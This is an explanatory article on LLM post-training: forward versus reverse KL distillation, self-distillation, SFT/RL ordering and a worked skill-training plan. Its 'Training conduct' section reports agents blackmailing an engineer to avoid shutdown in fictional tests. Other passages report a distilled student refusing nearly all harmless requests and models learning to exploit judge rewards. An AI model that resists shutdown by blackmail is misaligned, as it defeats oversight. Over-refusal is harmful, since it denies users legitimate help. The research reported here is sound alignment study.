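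The gap depends heavily on where the student starts:

| Student's probability for the right digit | Forward push | Reverse push |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.0016 |

A student that guesses among ten digits gets almost the same push from both. The explanation therefore applies best when the student is confidently wrong, as it may well be after learning 20 other tables perfectly. It may also help explain why students learned part of the new tables under reverse KL.

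To find out which part of the method mattered, Tang and Yang varied the direction of the KL and the author of the text separately. Recall of the new tables was as follows:

| Model | Reverse KL, student's text | Forward KL, student's text | Forward KL, teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.95% | 54.10% | 54.05% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.95% | 94.10% | 93.00% |

With forward KL, who wrote the text made almost no difference. The student didn't have to write the right digit itself, because the teacher's probabilities identified it at every point the student reached. Forward KL also taught Qwen3-4B to handle trees about as well as reverse KL did (76.4% against 76.8%), and a method that mixes the two for each token did better on both facts and trees. So the failure to learn facts comes from reverse KL, and a developer can avoid it while still training on the student's own text.

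Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, reached a similar conclusion with real code. They had a student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, complete programs that needed Python functions released after the model itself. On prompts where the student gave the start of the right function's name a probability of at most one in 1,000, forward KL, alone or mixed equally with reverse KL, soon brought the student up to the teacher's rate of naming the right function. Reverse KL alone was much slower. When the student was already fairly good at a task, reverse KL did at least as well as forward KL.

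They also prove that the time needed to teach a token with initial probability p grows only with log(1/p) under forward KL, but at least as fast as a power of 1/p under reverse KL. The exponent is very small for a large vocabulary (about 0.08 for 150,000 tokens), so the experiments are better evidence of a practical gap than the theorem is.

Forward KL requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student didn't write. Thinking Machines and the Motif team use a version that needs less computation and looks up only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. In the ten-digit example, the student writes the right digit once in 10,000 attempts. The other 9,999 times, the teacher's score shows that the digit was wrong but not which one was right. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) proves that learning from this feedback can require more data than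 learning from the teacher's full probabilities, in the worst case by a factor nearly proportional to the number of possible tokens. Teacher-written text avoids this problem because it shows what the teacher would write.

### When the student's own text helps

If forward KL works equally well on either model's text, it is less clear why the student should write any. In their September 2026 comparison, Piskorz and colleagues found that the methods reached almost the same best accuracy but differed greatly in how reliably they reached it. Average accuracy was 71–73% with forward KL, whichever model wrote the text, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. At the lower of two learning rates, reverse KL did much better on the student's own text.

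Training on the student's own text did help with harder problems. Among students that had practised Countdown with three numbers, those trained on their own text scored 10 to 15 points higher on a four-number version, with either forward or reverse KL. This lead didn't reliably last after RLVR. On longer mathematical solutions, averaging 622 tokens, own text with reverse KL did best, but each setup was run only once. Tang and Yang also found a benefit for trees, where training with forward KL on its own text made Qwen3-4B about twice as likely to write a given correct solution as training on the teacher's text did. This is what we would expect if training on its own text teaches a model to recover from its errors before they compound.

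Piskorz and colleagues found no such benefit when they measured forgetting. Whoever wrote the training text, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher. Some of the forgetting that earlier studies attributed to outside text may therefore have been caused by their learning rates.

Reverse KL gives little weight to tokens the student is unlikely to produce, which can also be useful. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept reasoning in English. Students trained with the other three combinations of text and KL switched almost completely to Spanish.

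### When distillation stalls

A larger model can be a less effective teacher than a copy of the student that has gone through further reinforcement learning. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of teacher over 200 updates. With the copies, the reverse KL fell by 96.2% on average, and the students closed 71–77% of the accuracy gap. With the larger models, it fell by 25.1%, and the students closed 13–47%.

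In the stalled runs, the logged gradients shrank early, while more than 60% of the gap between the student's and teacher's predictions remained. Zhao and colleagues call this a vanishing learning signal, but they don't establish its cause. They prove that distillation can bring a student close to a teacher whose parameters are near enough to its own. The copies' parameters differed from their students' by only 0.03% to 0.5%. SFT on the teacher's text beforehand didn't help in the two cases they followed through. A stalled run can still be worthwhile, since the largest gain, 22.8 points, came from one with a larger teacher that had gone through reinforcement learning.

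The teacher's own training seems to matter for the same reason. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student had five specialist teachers. It struggled to learn from two trained with SFT but matched the performance of one trained with reinforcement learning, which tends to keep a model close to its starting point. As a remedy, the paper proposes starting from a student whose parameters already combine those of its teachers.

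Teachers from another model family cause similar problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe a dilemma in which a similar teacher has little to add and a very different one gives grades the student can't use. In their runs, scores rose quickly and then levelled off, and when the student came from a different family, its scores declined. Their remedy uses the teacher only to decide which tokens in a successful rollout deserve the most credit. This raised Qwen3-4B's average score on a set of mathematics benchmarks from 46.3% to 59.0%, 3 points above ordinary distillation. But the weights the teacher gives to tokens only multiply the usual GRPO advantage, which is zero when every rollout fails, so the student learns nothing from those questions, just as with RLVR.

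The teacher can also give poor guidance on problems the student usually fails, because it has to continue from the student's mistakes and its predictions may fit the mistaken reasoning. The ice-cube example shows this on a small scale, since the wrong answer at the end got almost no penalty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 problems that it solved at most three quarters of the time. The KL kept falling, but accuracy didn't rise. All eight set-ups they counted did worse than the untrained student. A software fault is unlikely, because the same program raised a weaker model's score on school word problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

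The size of the damage is very uncertain. Most of these tests used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where three runs of the same set-up changed the score by 0, −6.7 and −20 points. The untrained student scored between 40% and 46.7% on repeated tests. The comparison with school problems also changed both the model and the difficulty. The result is a reason to include problems the student can partly solve, but it doesn't show that distillation always fails on hard ones.

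Grading whole responses instead of single tokens also risks rewarding the student for steering towards text where its predictions already match the teacher's. Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, with a teacher that refused 17.5% of the harmless ones. After training, the student refused nearly all of the harmless requests. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions differ very little once a refusal has begun. Grading each token separately avoided this problem.

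### A model as its own teacher

On-policy distillation requires a better model than the student, and a developer at the frontier may not have one. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The student is given only the problem and generates a response, and the teacher uses the solution to grade each token. The teacher and student share a vocabulary and start from the same parameters, which avoids some of the mismatch between different models.

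The extra information makes the teacher stronger, but only to a limited extent. Yang and colleagues gave a model worked solutions to 116 problems that it didn't always solve, and its accuracy rose by 27 points. But on the 57 it had never solved, its accuracy reached only 17.5%, even with the solutions.

A teacher with extra information may also set a bad example. If it knows which of two doors hides a prize, it goes straight to that door. A student who doesn't know should look for clues first, but imitating the teacher trains it to pick a door without looking. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes robotics research on this problem, known as the imitation gap. It reports that the same extra information harmed models trained for long reasoning but helped ordinary instruction-following models. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language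 Models* (2026) compared teachers that saw the full solution, only the answer, or material from an unrelated problem. One long-reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse in every condition.

Some evidence suggests that self-distillation can teach facts. Tang and Yang cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which a student acquired new knowledge from a copy of itself that had the information in its prompt. This result doesn't fit a general rule that on-policy distillation can't teach facts, and it makes the details of the method more important.

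An older version of the model can also be the teacher. In the Thinking Machines experiment, training on company documents raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%, even though the training data included its own chat answers. The original Qwen3-8B then graded the new model's responses to ordinary chat prompts. After this training, instruction-following recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%, although the original model had never seen the documents. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA similarly used an earlier checkpoint to teach Nemotron 3 Ultra in areas that none of its specialist models covered.

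## In what order to train

Developers usually train on worked examples (SFT) first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. SFT is much faster when successes are rare. In the earlier example of a decisive token with a probability of one in a million, SFT raises the probability to 10% in about 12 updates, while on-policy training takes about a million. Going from 10% to 90% takes on-policy training only about 27 updates. SFT would still be faster, at about 13, but developers switch because further SFT can damage other skills and gives the model no practice in continuing from its own text.

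Zhao and colleagues argue that the order of stages should depend on what limits the model. It may have almost no chance of producing a correct response, it may make mistakes when it continues from its own text, or it may lose old skills when a new stage begins. On this view, a model that never succeeds should start with examples, but one that already succeeds sometimes may not need them.

### Dividing a fixed budget

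In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The task was arithmetic word problems, with difficulty set by the number of operations, and pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10. They counted a response as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

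The pre-trained model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 tries. Training on these problems with GRPO raised pass@128 by as much as 42% on problems harder than those in pre-training. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO improved one-try accuracy but never pass@128. Training on problems far too hard for the model didn't bring the same gains.

Zhang and colleagues then divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and GRPO, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Mid-training used next-token prediction on solved problems. To compare costs, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

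$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\, N\, r\, L$$

Here N is the number of problems, r is the number of rollouts per problem (6), and L is the length in tokens (2,048). Training on one problem therefore uses about as much compute as mid-training on 20,000 tokens.

On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, mid-training followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone by 10.8%. One-try accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations was highest when GRPO got only 20% of the compute and mid-training got the rest, but for the harder problems it was better to give GRPO 80%.

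Mid-training included correct solutions that the GRPO-only model wasn't trained on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. But it shows that examples can be worth using even when the model already succeeds occasionally. The models were tiny, and all the training data closely resembled the test problems, so the best percentages may be quite different in other settings.

Another experiment tested how much early exposure a model needs. Pre-training included problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only the simplest problems, those with two operations, in another, such as teachers in a school. GRPO then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of pre-training, the model didn't learn to solve longer problems in that setting. With 1%, or about 100 million tokens, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

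### Facts first, then practice in combining them

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, divided a fixed set of questions instead of a fixed amount of compute. Their source was a medical knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drug treats which disease. From it they made 24,660 multiple-choice questions that each required a chain of one to three facts, with written reasoning for each. The test questions required two to five. Qwen3-8B scored as follows:

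| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.0% |
| GRPO on 5,000 questions | 69.4% |
| GRPO on all 24,660 | 70.2% |
| SFT alone | 70.9% |
| SFT on 19,660, then GRPO on the other 5,000 | 79.5% |
| The same split, with a different reward | 82.2% |

The reward in the last row gave credit for mentioning the right entities from the graph and penalised wrong answers heavily. The other GRPO rows used a pass-or-fail reward.

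A lack of successes can't explain why GRPO alone did so little, since the model started at 65% accuracy and guessing among four options gets 25%. Kansal and Jha suggest that the model needed to learn the facts before it could practise combining them. That seems plausible, because a reward for the right letter gives very little information about a missing medical fact. Their GRPO runs used only two rollouts per question, which may have held back the GRPO-only models, but the same set-up added almost 9 points after SFT.

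The size of the gain is uncertain. After the same SFT, scores ranged from 55% to 82% depending on the reward, and adding credit for the right entities to the pass-or-fail reward lowered the score from 79.5% to 68.0%. Results from a larger model are more reassuring. Qwen3-14B scored 76.0% after SFT on all 24,660 questions and 83.6% when Kansal and Jha reserved 5,000 of them for GRPO. The advantage was largest, at 11 points, on questions that required five facts.

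### Starting without examples

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tested how early in pre-training reinforcement learning can work. It trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, including plenty of mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. It then trained each checkpoint further with SFT, GRPO, or SFT followed by GRPO. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone did about as well as SFT followed by GRPO.

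A success rate of 2% is high enough for practice to work, because if every problem had that rate, nearly half of all groups of 32 rollouts would contain a success. But the early runs were unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs never improved, and the reported scores come from runs that did. In one failed run, the reward on validation problems rose only to 10%, which the model earned for using the right format.

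*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* argues that the narrowing seen in earlier work is largely a product of the SFT stage, because GRPO lowered pass@32 only when it followed SFT. But SFT had already raised pass@32 substantially, and from 10 billion tokens on, both routes ended at about the same level. SFT therefore did much of the widening that GRPO did when GRPO came first. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall when they applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-7B, so narrowing can happen without an SFT stage.

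On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, GRPO alone did worse than SFT followed by GRPO at every checkpoint. A model four times the size had the same gap. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pre-training largely closed the gap. So a developer can skip the SFT examples if pre-training has covered the skill well enough, but using a larger model does not replace that pre-training.

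SFT also lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while GRPO left them almost unchanged. SFT's learning rate was 40 times higher, which may explain part of the difference. SFT worked much better with about 23 different solutions per problem than with one, and with the larger set it reached a higher pass@32 than GRPO. A developer with many varied solutions therefore has a stronger reason to start with SFT.

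### Choosing the checkpoint for reinforcement learning

A developer who starts with SFT has to decide when to stop. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that the checkpoint with the highest test score, the obvious choice, is often the wrong one. They trained hundreds of models on mathematics with SFT and then GRPO, using over a million GPU-hours. In one set of Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after GRPO.

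For example, suppose that after SFT, model A solves half the problems every time and the rest never, so it scores 50%, while model B solves every problem 40% of the time, so it scores 40%. With eight rollouts per problem, each of model A's groups contains only successes or only failures, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. About 98% of model B's groups contain both, so model B can learn far more from RL despite its lower SFT score.

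Kang and colleagues found two common ways to raise the SFT score without a matching gain after GRPO. One was to repeat the same examples many times. Eight passes through the data gave a higher SFT score than two, but a worse model after GRPO. The other was to train on the shortest solutions, which are easy to imitate. With Qwen3-4B, more SFT examples greatly improved the SFT score but left the score after GRPO about the same.

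Pass@64 after SFT was a better guide. Kang and colleagues measured how well each score ranked the SFT models by their results after GRPO, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model and what varied | Ranking by pass@1 | Ranking by pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, amount of SFT | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, amount of SFT | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

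Loss on held-out examples was about as good a guide when only the amount of SFT varied. It rises when a model starts to memorise its training examples, even while the test score is still improving. It doesn't work for comparing data sets, because some are harder to predict than others.

Repetition and lack of variety in the SFT examples did the damage, so these results don't mean that developers should keep SFT to a minimum. The Mistral model's performance after GRPO kept improving as the number of different SFT examples grew.

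### Published pipelines

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of starting with a small set of examples. *What Broke & Why* summarises its training in four stages: SFT on a small, curated set of long solutions, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, a new round of SFT on the resulting model's best outputs, and more reinforcement learning. The Qwen team followed a similar sequence for Qwen3.

Reports from 2026 keep this general order but use SFT for very different purposes. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a model for operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Its SFT stage had only 25 updates and 1,410 examples, 405 of which covered problems the base model had never solved. The stated aim was to make useful attempts more likely during the GRPO stage that followed. The GRPO reward also distinguished between kinds of failure, so a group with no correct response could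 still produce an update.

*Rufus-Air* uses SFT to build broad abilities, expecting reinforcement learning only to refine them, and explicitly rejects the idea of SFT as a warm-up. It orders the later reinforcement learning stages by how easily a model could exploit each reward. Rewards from checking programs came first and most rewards from judge models came later, which gave the model less time to find the judges' weaknesses. Instruction-following training used a judge model but ran early, because the model could already do most of what the judge checked for and had little to gain by gaming it.

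The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a reason closer to the experiments on combining skills. The model's developers used SFT to teach single reasoning skills because they regard these as a prerequisite for combining skills through reinforcement learning. They also added successful responses from preliminary reinforcement learning runs to the SFT data, so later versions could learn many times from a success that was rare in one run.

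These reports explain their developers' choices, but they are weak evidence that the order is the best one, because few developers train the same large model twice with the stages rearranged. SFT isn't always necessary, since Ring-Zero's developers skipped it.

### Training conduct

The same reasoning applies to how a model behaves towards people. Reward can strengthen good conduct or discourage bad conduct only if the model sometimes shows that conduct in training. Suppose a model would take a harmful action once in 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. If training includes 1,000 such attempts, there is about a 90% chance that the action never occurs and so is never penalised. If training doesn't include that kind of task at all, any improvement has to carry over from other situations.

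Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic paper, gave this kind of reason for training in two stages. They started with a model that was helpful but would also comply with harmful requests:

1. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. It repeated this several times with different principles.
2. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the final rewritten answers.
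3. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a model judged which of each pair better followed a principle.
4. These judgements, together with human judgements of helpfulness, trained a reward model for reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues say the supervised stage was mainly meant to change the model's answers so as to "reduce the need for exploration" later and shorten reinforcement learning. A lack of good answers is less of an obstacle here than with a pass-or-fail reward, because even if all the answers to a request are harmful, a reward model can score some as less harmful than others, so training can improve them step by step.

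A more recent Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), shows what can happen when training leaves out a type of situation. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories. The models misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have caused the behaviour, because conduct improved during that stage.

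Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of SFT data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model misbehaved in three such tests:

| SFT data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good responses to similar dilemmas, sampled without special instructions | 15% |
| Good responses to similar dilemmas, sampled with instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning | 3% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, rewritten to fit Claude's constitution | about 1% |
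| The same kind of advice without the rewriting | 19% |

The constitution is Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The researchers removed the extra instructions before training, so the model learned to respond the same way without them. Selecting good responses from the model's ordinary output helped little, even though every example showed the right action. The better data contained reasoning that the model rarely wrote unprompted. This resembles using hints for hard problems.

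Before the chat examples, Anthropic now also trains on documents that discuss the constitution or tell stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, a large set of these documents reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also converted such documents into questions and answers, and found that the original documents taught the constitution's contents better. They report that documents, SFT and varied reinforcement learning each reduced misconduct, and that the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

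Documents may also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same examples of liking certain cheeses. One set of documents explained the preference by affordability and the other by support for America. Each model then applied the explanation from its documents to other choices. Examples often fit several principles, so it makes sense to teach the intended principle first.

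The strongest evidence against relying on documents is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents about AIs that behave well, and a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. Both then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The two models still differed on multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents. On realistic chat tests they mostly scored about the same, and on agent tests neither differed clearly from a model that had seen no such documents.

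The two companies' results are compatible. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so no later stage built on what the documents had taught. Its documents were also about AIs in general, whereas many of Anthropic's described Claude's own character. Either difference could matter, and no published experiment has tested them separately.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on documents, then with SFT, and then with reinforcement learning. For SFT, the model answered questions with a constitution in its prompt, and the researchers trained it on the suitable answers with the constitution removed. By the end, it almost always showed two harmless preferences from the constitution that it had rarely shown before. But later reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the constitution's rules still taught the models to break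 them. Developers therefore still need to check what later rewards encourage, even when a model behaves well early in training.

### A worked decision for one new skill

Suppose a company has its own language for querying stock records, and the base model has never seen it. The company has a manual, 300 queries written by staff, and 500 questions with known answers. A program can run a query and check the result. The company plans to use GRPO with 48 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. It sets aside 100 questions for measurements and another 100 for a final test, leaving 300 for practice.

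Before any training, it samples 64 responses to each of the 100 measurement questions, with the sampling settings it will use in training. Generating these 6,400 responses takes about as much compute as generating those for eight training steps. Someone reads a selection of the failures, because a length limit or a formatting fault could account for many of them. Someone also checks the successes, because a meaningless query that returns nothing will pass if, for instance, the right answer is "none". Running every query on a second database with different records catches most of these accidental passes. Giving credit for correct steps can also help. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised one-try accuracy by 4 to 5% on their harder problems.

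Next, the company estimates how many groups will contain both successes and failures. If p_i is the success rate on question i, the expected number in one pass through the questions is

$$M = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^{16}-p_i^{16}\right]$$

If the model solves 60 of the 100 questions 10% of the time and never solves the rest, M is about 49. Almost half the groups are useful, so the company can start GRPO immediately. If the model solves only ten questions, each once in 64 tries, M is about 2. GRPO might still work, but it would waste most of its compute. If all 6,400 responses fail, the average success rate is probably below 0.05%, so GRPO would get at most about one success every three training steps, and perhaps none.

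When successes are rare or absent, the company tests single operations, such as filtering a table or joining two tables. It tests each one with and without the relevant manual page in the prompt. The results point to different next stages:

| Result | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Sound successes on many questions | GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward |
| Sound successes on only a few questions | GRPO with hints, or with easier questions that use the same operations |
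| No successes, but every operation is reliable | SFT on queries that combine operations, then GRPO |
| An operation works only with the manual page | SFT on the model's correct queries, with the page deleted from the prompt |
| An operation fails even with the page | SFT on examples from staff or a stronger model, or mid-training if a lot is missing |

The first row is the amplification regime, the third is composition-limited, and the last two are acquisition-limited.

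Suppose the model answers no complete question correctly. It filters correctly 95% of the time, but it joins two tables correctly only when the manual page is in the prompt, and then only 60% of the time. The company has it write many joins with the page in the prompt, keeps the correct ones, deletes the page from their prompts and fine-tunes the model on them. Joins now work 85% of the time without the page, but all 6,400 attempts at complete questions still fail. The model can do each operation but has not learned to combine them, so the company fine-tunes it on 200 of the staff queries, chosen because they need several operations, and keeps the other 100 to measure held-out loss.

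The company saves a checkpoint after each pass through these examples. After two passes, the model solves 12% of the measurement questions with one try and 70% with 64 tries. After eight passes, it solves 18% with one try and 45% with 64, and the held-out loss has risen. The company should start GRPO from the earlier checkpoint, because that model produces correct answers to learn from on far more questions.

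During GRPO, the company samples the practice questions again every few hundred steps. It drops those the model always solves and adds harder ones as the model begins to solve them. It also tests the model on ordinary tasks, since the SFT stages may have damaged other skills. If the model still never solves some questions when its progress on the rest has levelled off, the company repeats the tests of single operations on those questions alone, because they may need an operation that the others didn't.
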